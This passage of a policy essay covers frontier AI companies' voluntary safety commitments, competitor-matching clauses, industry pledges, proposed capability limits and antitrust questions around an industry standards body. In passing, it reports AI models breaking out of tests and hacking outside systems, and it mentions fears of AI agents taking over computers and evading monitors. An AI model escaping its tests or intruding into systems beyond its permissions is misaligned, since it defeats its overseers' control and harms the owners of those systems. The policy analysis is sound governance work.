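Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five. At least one leading developer is missing from nearly every list of signatories. These gaps matter for regulatory goodwill because Malhotra and colleagues found in experiments that voluntary programmes reduced demand for stricter rules only when almost the whole industry had joined.

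### What the frameworks contain

The 12 company frameworks overlap most on commitments that let a company keep developing models. METR found that all 12 describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and that 11 cover the security of model weights. Nine set conditions for holding back a release. Only eight set conditions for halting development; the exceptions are Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Seven include a plan for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Without such a plan, a company can underestimate how dangerous its model is and conclude that it needs no further safeguards.

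The frameworks also cover different dangers. Cohere's addresses malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, while Google DeepMind's addresses weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research and models that pursue goals of their own. People who hear that both companies have a safety framework might reasonably assume that they made similar promises.

### What the signers did

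*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company that secured its weights well but published nothing about it would also score zero, so this score measures disclosure better than security. Even so, when outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping its commitments, its rivals have little assurance that they can keep theirs without falling behind.

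The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, relies on judgement more than on a checklist. For the edition of December 2025, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, drawing on public documents and on companies' answers to a survey. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing, the results were:

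| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C |
| xAI | 1.17 | D |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | D− |

Meta and Alibaba are among the richest companies in the table, but they scored about the same as DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are far smaller, so lack of money does not explain the low grades. The top three probably scored higher because their leaders and staff care more about severe risks, or because they are more eager for regulators and customers to think they do.

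Both studies predate the incidents of 2026, and neither would have helped anyone predict them. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades in the index, broke out of tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta, which had a D, disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic and OpenAI may run more dangerous tests than most developers and look harder for failures. But published policies were a large part of what the graders could see, and the July intrusions happened because nobody had switched on some monitors or checked some connections.

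xAI and Google were also late on safety promises when no accident had occurred, and neither company lost anything obvious as a result. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months, but released the final version in August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, some weeks before it published a safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

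### Permission to match a rival

Several frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, found such provisions, explicit or implied, in the frameworks of at least six of the 13 organisations that had published one by October 2025. (Its total is higher than METR's because it includes Shanghai AI Lab.)

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has the most detailed clause on responding to competitors. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

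Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a looser test. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

The other four companies reach a similar result less directly. Google DeepMind may relax its security levels if public models with much the same abilities have weaker security. Meta treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without that model, so a rival's equally capable model could keep Meta's from being classed as critical. Microsoft and Amazon measure how much a model adds to tools people already have, and Microsoft explicitly counts open-weight models among those tools.

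The earliest frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such general permission. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, and by April 2025 the other five companies had published their own provisions. The companies may have been responding to competition or copying one another's drafting, but the documents are not enough to tell which.

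#### When total risk would rise

The clauses rest on a reasonable argument. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, restricting a similar model protects nobody and loses its developer customers. GovAI accepts that this sounds sensible but shows that it depends on many assumptions.

The company must first know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Developers have difficulty measuring even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold that called for stronger protection, but it applied that protection anyway. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because some are secret and others do not show in a model's answers.

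Then the company must be right that its own change makes no difference. For deliberate misuse, this requires that attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because attackers can combine the models' different strengths.

The reasoning mostly fails for accidents. Suppose a careless developer has 10 million users and a careful one has 90 million. If the careful developer also drops its protections for people in mental distress, the number of people using an unprotected product rises from 10 million to 100 million. The reasoning also fails for loss of control. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two such models have an almost 2% chance, and more if they can help each other.

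Very few cases would pass the overall-risk test in OpenAI's clause if the company applied it strictly. But OpenAI itself decides whether a case passes, and it would be deciding while losing business to the rival in question.

#### How standards erode

A series of decisions could do harm even if each one is correct. Suppose ten developers relax a safeguard in turn, and each considers the 5% it adds to the total risk too small to matter. Together they raise the risk by 63%. GovAI calls this a "boiling frog" effect, as opposed to the sudden collapse that a single defector could set off. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow either process, but because the promise is relative to the least careful firm, that firm ends up setting the standard.

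Even a small start-up that published a capable open model without safeguards might meet the conditions under which several large companies' frameworks let them relax their own safeguards. Large developers therefore have another reason, besides fear of backlash, to want small ones covered by a shared baseline. Small developers, in turn, worry that a large company could cite their models to justify a decision it wanted to make anyway.

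The clauses carry some risk for the companies that use them. GovAI points out that a firm will struggle to convince a court that a harm was unforeseeable if it identified the danger in writing, protected against it and then removed the protection. Showing that a competitor's product could have done the same harm would not necessarily help. Some courts have held each of several employers liable for a worker's asbestos illness, even though the worker would still have fallen ill if any one of them had not exposed him to it.

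### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In February 2026 Anthropic went beyond a competitor clause by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and moves some of the strongest protections into the second group.

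Anthropic's stated reason is a version of the race problem that economists have modelled. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic still promises to act alone in some ways, mainly by publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for reducing them. It would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

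Critics saw Anthropic as abandoning its best-known promise under commercial pressure. A more sympathetic reading is that it withdrew a promise it no longer expected to keep, which is better than leaving the promise in place and breaking it when it mattered. Either way, the company with the highest grade in the safety index concluded that it should not bear the most expensive safeguards alone, so a less committed rival seems unlikely to do so. A shared baseline probably needs a mutual agreement or a law to include safeguards that would make a developer fall behind its competitors.

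### September 2026: the call to slow down

Seven months later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for such an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally badly behaved group of AI agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

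Amodei also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the intrusion had happened to them, not just to OpenAI. A competitor thus voluntarily accepted spillover from the incident before any regulator imposed it.

The plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require other developers to do the same. The evaluators' role resembles that of bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, badges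 and company laptops.

Rivals responded within hours. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Altman also called resident evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too.

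Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Members of Congress were demanding action, and an election was less than two months away. If so, the industry was trying to forestall regulation, although the same events would also have alarmed sincerely worried people. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

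Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. An agreed limit on the pace of development tends to preserve the leading company's advantage. That doesn't make the proposal insincere, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the limit.

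Altman and Amodei differed on how much companies could do alone. Altman said OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support. The antitrust lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development suggests Amodei's caution was justified, at least for limits on speed, although a company can invite evaluators into its offices without any agreement with a competitor.

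The plan also made slowing down conditional on competition between countries. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. His estimate of a safe pace therefore depends on the size of that lead, which outsiders can measure only roughly.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should also assess it, and an independent committee of the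 board should oversee all three.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility", while Amodei said it was only "a start". The accord leaves out any limit on speed, the part of Amodei's plan that would have burdened the signatories most.

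Still, in 17 days outside evaluation had gone from one company's offer to a pledge by six companies. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, a step towards the industry body they are now building. Competition on safety can evidently lead companies to promise more as well as less, at least when the promises require fairly little of them, a scandal is recent and the president is asking them to sign.

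#### What the evaluators could publish

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators were to track how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

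This is much better than self-assessment because someone outside the company has seen the evidence. But readers, including rivals who want to know whether Anthropic is honoring an agreement, have to trust METR. Nuclear operators solved a similar problem by sharing inspection grades privately among chief executives. AI developers would find that harder, since the details that prove a company is going slowly may also help competitors speed up their own work.

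### November and December: the Paris Call and proposed limits

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta, which had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, did not sign, and neither did the American and Chinese governments.

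Signing such a text requires almost nothing new from a company that already tests its models and reports incidents, so the burden of complying is unlikely to be a major reason Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, as OpenAI's July disclosure was to Anthropic.

In the same month, Amodei (2026) made more demanding proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, but asking for a law on all five points is in effect an admission that leading by example and voluntary agreement may not be enough.

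In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a shared yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Under his proposal, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross a limit only when its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

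On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards work before going further. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. They would include even well-behaved systems, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

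Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but found three faults with using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity does not measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. Developers can also shift the figure by changing how they train or test the model. Finally, a limit on the first stage of training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

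oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists figures that make the first fault plain. The measure here is pretraining loss, which rises and falls with perplexity.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

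A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall ability, skill at evading monitors and how much AI accelerates AI research. That would be harder to cheat but harder to agree on, and companies would have more measures to dispute when one of them approached a limit. Each laboratory measures loss with its own code, so for now they can compare only how fast their losses fall.

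This exchange improved on earlier promises in one respect. Most earlier commitments left each company to define its own limit, but here two competitors published commercially sensitive figures and argued about how to define one, though neither had agreed to stop at a particular number.

### Staff, customers, investors and insurers

Amodei believes that recruits have made Anthropic's rivals more careful. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in giving this account, but it is plausible because a few hundred researchers can decide whether a laboratory succeeds. Staff can also embarrass their employer, as when an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with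 a public warning about the dangers of AI, shortly before the industry's leaders endorsed slowing down.

Employees seem to have less influence over daily decisions. Basu notes that on the day of the White House Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

Customers push developers toward both stronger and weaker safeguards. GovAI thinks a reputation for safety may earn a company a "trust premium", and a hospital or bank has good reason to pay it. But customers notice a safeguard mostly when it refuses a legitimate request, which Anthropic's new filter does more often than the old one. A powerful customer can also demand fewer restrictions. The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for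 domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Investors have not yet shown that they will pay for caution. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" but also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company that needs this much money has to keep growing, and ABC News lists the planned share offerings as one of the obstacles to a slowdown.

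Insurers could charge AI firms with good safety records less, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with reactor operators. So far, many have preferred to withdraw from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI at the start of 2026. An exclusion gives developers no incentive to adopt any particular safety practice, though business customers who find that their AI losses are uninsured may start to question their suppliers more closely.

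Of these four groups, staff have probably done the most to get the leading laboratories to make commitments. Employees are much less likely to apply that pressure at a start-up where all ten of them own shares. Customers and insurers are more likely to matter there, but neither has asked for much.

### Mid-sized and small developers

Mid-sized developers have adopted more safety commitments than their usual portrayal as careless followers suggests. Cohere made the White House and Seoul commitments, published a safety framework and signed the European code. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the code, but METR does not count it among developers with published frameworks. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42, based in Abu Dhabi, have frameworks.

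Small firms are rare on these lists, except in Europe, where many of the code's signatories are little-known companies. Most of these companies accepted only the duties on transparency and copyright, because the chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. The large number of small signatories is therefore weak evidence that small developers test their models for severe risks.

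The clearest exception is Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models. METR describes its policy as covering four threats, including hacking and help with biological weapons, and relying heavily on scores in standard tests. Magic promises to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before it releases a frontier coding model. A small firm can afford to make this kind of promise because the expensive work begins only if its model becomes good enough to need it. But a firm without its own testers may be late to notice when its model reaches that point.

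Many small developers have not signed any safety commitments because nobody asked them to. Governments and summit organisers invited well-known companies, and it was easier for the White House to convene six chief executives than several thousand founders. The commitments also concern catastrophes that only the most capable models could cause, so a firm that adapts another company's model for dentists may reasonably think they do not apply to it.

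Cost also deters developers. They need staff to answer resident evaluators' questions, and few organisations can do METR's job. The worked example of one large firm and ten small ones showed that a start-up can lose money by adopting a baseline even when it would benefit if every firm adopted it.

Developers also have a legal reason not to publish safety commitments. An American company that breaks a published commitment may face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. Large developers accept that risk because governments, staff and journalists expect them to publish a safety framework. A start-up gets little credit for publishing one, and its lawyer may well advise against it.

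## Industry-run standards bodies: what firms and regulators gain and lose

Most voluntary commitments leave each developer to decide whether it has kept its word. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to change this by founding an organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would write common safety standards and approve the auditors who check compliance. They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Federal law requires stockbrokers to join FINRA, and a government agency can overrule it, but the AI companies' plan so far includes neither mandatory membership nor government oversight of this kind.

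### The plan

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body that would check the strongest models before developers released them. He said industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and a great deal of computing power, according to The Straits Times. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The talks began before Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

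Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order on one. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 李 attributes the order's failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. They are going ahead without federal oversight partly because the order failed.

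The authority would support independent testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how laboratories should keep their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. The working group has not decided whether the authority should also run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests some models, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for the job. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers. Without such powers, the authority could not stop a developer from releasing a model that had failed a test.

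Membership is just as vague. The first round of evaluations would probably not include Meta and many developers of open models, but the standards could apply to their models once they reach a certain level of capability. The authority would define that level, so its three founders could end up deciding which of their competitors need an assessment.

The working group has discussed prominent people for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, although it had not approached everyone on its list. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR evaluates models made by the authority's founding companies, and it might need accreditation from the body Barnes would be advising. Few people can test frontier models, so the authority will struggle to find experts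 without such ties.

In late September the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

### Objections from outside

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but questions who will write them, who will have a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere has published a safety framework and signed the European code, so his complaint is hard to dismiss as opposition to all rules. But Cohere competes with all three founders for business customers, and would gain if buyers distrusted their standard.

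Huang's objection is more fundamental, because he rejects the danger that the authority is supposed to address. He has said that predictions that AI could destroy humanity are irresponsible and have no scientific basis. Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer, and a body that slowed development or reduced the number of developers could cost it sales. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Yet at the end of September both men's companies signed the White House Accord, which includes outside audits. They may object less to audits than to rivals running them, or they may have found the Accord easy to sign because it has no legal force.

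Developers of open models fear that they will have no say in writing standards that later become a condition of doing business. Whether their models can be certified depends largely on how the authority words its requirements. If it certified only models whose developer could monitor every use and cut off a dangerous customer, no downloadable model could pass, however carefully its developer had tested it. The authority could instead limit how much a model helps an attacker after somebody has tried to strip out its safeguards. Some open models would still fail, but because of their capabilities rather than how they were released.

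A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that the same companies set up with Microsoft, had a more basic doubt. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

The founders have reasonable answers to some of these objections. They asked for federal oversight before proposing to go without it. Industry money would let the authority buy computing power that Congress has shown no sign of providing, and a capability-based threshold would apply to the founders' own models first. These answers don't address Gomez's point about who gets a vote. FINRA reserves three board seats for small firms, which elect their own representatives, and the AI companies could copy that provision without waiting for a law.

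### When rivals may agree

Any such body has to deal with antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, whatever the firms hoped to achieve. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Joint tests and shared incident reports would normally fall under the rule of reason. A joint pause is riskier because, as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), a court could see it as a restriction of output, like an agreement among oil companies to pump less.

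Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court refused to weigh public safety against competition because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers would have a stronger defence if they argued that a common test helps competition by letting customers compare products. This argument works well for a published safety standard, but it would do little to defend an agreement to stop training.

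A company's lawyers may consider even lawful cooperation too risky, because a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses. The director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training on its answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives this as an example of antitrust law's chilling effect and notes that the Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies as members. Small developers have fewer lawyers to review contact with competitors and no established group through which to cooperate.

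Others think the companies exaggerate the antitrust problem. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of a group of specialists consulted in November opposed an exemption but wanted government guidance. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

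Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. That would suit a standards body, which takes months to set up anyway, better than researchers who have just found a flaw in several companies' models. Just Security points out a further limit of guidance, which is that it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

#### When a standard shuts competitors out

One of the Chamber's specialists warned of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In the best-known American case, a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wiring in buildings sought approval for its product in the country's main electrical code in 1980. Steel producers, who said that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes, recruited about 230 people to join the standards association and vote no at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme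 Court ruled in 1988 that the steel producer being sued could be liable under antitrust law, even though the association was private and state governments chose for themselves whether to adopt its code.

The fumes may have been a real hazard, but the steel producers got into trouble because they won by packing the meeting instead of persuading the association's experts. Open-model developers would have a similar complaint if three makers of closed models wrote a standard that only closed models could meet, and cloud companies or insurers then refused to deal with anyone without a certificate. The three companies could defend themselves much more easily if competitors could vote, see the evidence behind each requirement and appeal.

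The law already rewards this behaviour. Since 2004, a standards organisation that notifies the government of its work has been liable only for the actual losses it causes, not triple that amount, and courts must apply the rule of reason to it. To qualify, it needs an open process with a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body controlled by three companies would probably not qualify. The law protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part in its meetings.

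### What the Banks-Schiff bill would exempt

Companies would get much broader protection from the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but its text reaches further. The bill lists six kinds of risk:

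- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in ways that seriously threaten national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially weakens people's ability to oversee it or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
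- security weaknesses that could lead to any of them, or that serve one of the four countries.

Firms could exchange information or help one another to reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release without waiting for approval, as long as they first described the risk and the proposed restriction to the Justice Department in writing. If somebody sued, the firms would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

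| What rivals might agree to do | Likely position today | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports and attack methods | Probably lawful, judged case by case | Exempt for the listed risks |
| Write a common test that any firm can use | Usually lawful if the process is open | Partly exempt |
| Delay a dangerous model together | Could be automatically illegal | Exempt after written notice |
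| Refuse to supply firms without a safety certificate | Possibly an illegal boycott | Unclear |
| Fix prices or divide customers | Automatically illegal | Still illegal |

The bill's drafting leaves it unclear whether suppliers may jointly refuse to supply start-ups. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal, but the bill's sentence about boycotts refers only to the exemption for sharing information. The separate exemption for joint restrictions covers limits on the "use" of AI, and a group of suppliers might argue that this includes cutting off start-ups they consider unsafe. They would have to prove an exclusively protective purpose, which would be difficult if the start-ups competed with them. Congress could remove the doubt by repeating the boycott sentence in the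 exemption for joint restrictions.

The written notices would also be secret, with good reason, since a notice might describe a dangerous flaw that nobody has fixed. But a small developer affected by a joint restriction could not read its justification and would have to sue to find out more.

Two Just Security contributors who advised the bill's sponsors consider abuse highly unlikely given these safeguards. The bill would also protect developers of any size, but it would not cover everything in a shared baseline. Companies would get no exemption for agreeing on protections for teenagers who use chatbots or on refusing to make sexualised images, although governments have already responded to failures in both areas.

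The idea of an antitrust exemption drew opposition once companies began asking for one that would let them slow down together. OpenAI asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senators had also worked on a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to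 defense bill*).

Ferguson's suspicion fits the economics of raising rivals' costs, because the combination he described would let large firms help write rules that are expensive to follow and coordinate their responses. But he opposed withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, so he may be more willing to issue new guidance than to support an exemption.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state government can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety despite federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to replace competition with regulation, but it requires them to supervise any private firms that carry this out. In 2015 it denied antitrust immunity to a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. An industry-run AI authority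 without state supervision would fail the same test.

### FINRA, the model for the plan

FINRA looks like the industry body that Hassabis described. Brokerage firms fund it, and it writes detailed rules and can fine firms or ban brokers. It employs around 4,000 people, nearly as many as the SEC, the federal agency that oversees it. This gives the government thousands of inspectors at no cost to taxpayers.

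FINRA's authority comes from Congress. A firm that trades shares for the public usually has to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its punishments and can remove its officers. Brokers cannot avoid FINRA's rules by resigning, so it largely avoids the free riding that troubled the chemical industry. INPO, the nuclear operators' body, managed without a law that compelled membership, but it had the support of a federal regulator and a shared insurer. An AI authority would start without compulsory membership, a federal regulator or a shared insurer to support it.

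Mandatory membership in an industry body may also be lawful only if the government supervises that body. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. If Congress required AI developers to join an industry authority, courts would probably require that a government agency be able to overrule it.

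#### Small brokers

FINRA's fees rise with revenue, but even the smallest firms pay a minimum. For most of the 2010s, the main annual fee was $1,200 for any firm with revenue up to $1 million. That was 0.12% of revenue for a firm that took in $1 million and 0.6% for one that took in $200,000. These fees are small compared with the cost of following the rules. Like the brokerage arm of a large bank, a two-person firm must appoint a chief compliance officer, write procedures for supervising its staff and test them every year, although one person may hold several posts.

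FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Small firms complain that compliance costs drove many of them out. The financial crisis, cheap online trading and a move towards investment advice, which FINRA does not regulate, also reduced the number, and it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

FINRA has tried to deal with firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Since 2022 it has been able to require a firm to set money aside if its disciplinary record is far worse than those of other firms its size. An AI authority could impose a similar requirement on a start-up that had repeatedly ignored incident reports. Unlike compulsory insurance, this would impose costs only on developers that had given cause for concern.

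#### FINRA's record

Gomez's charge of a cartel has a precedent in FINRA's history. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers' self-regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police its members and been too close to the dealers. The association, which later became the main part of FINRA, promised to spend $100 million on better enforcement and put regulation in a separate subsidiary. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

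The self-regulator had left the dealers alone while they overcharged the public, though it had not set the prices itself. Two government agencies investigated and forced it to reform. If the authority were purely private, an outsider would still have to notice the problem, and no agency would have the power to reorganise the authority.

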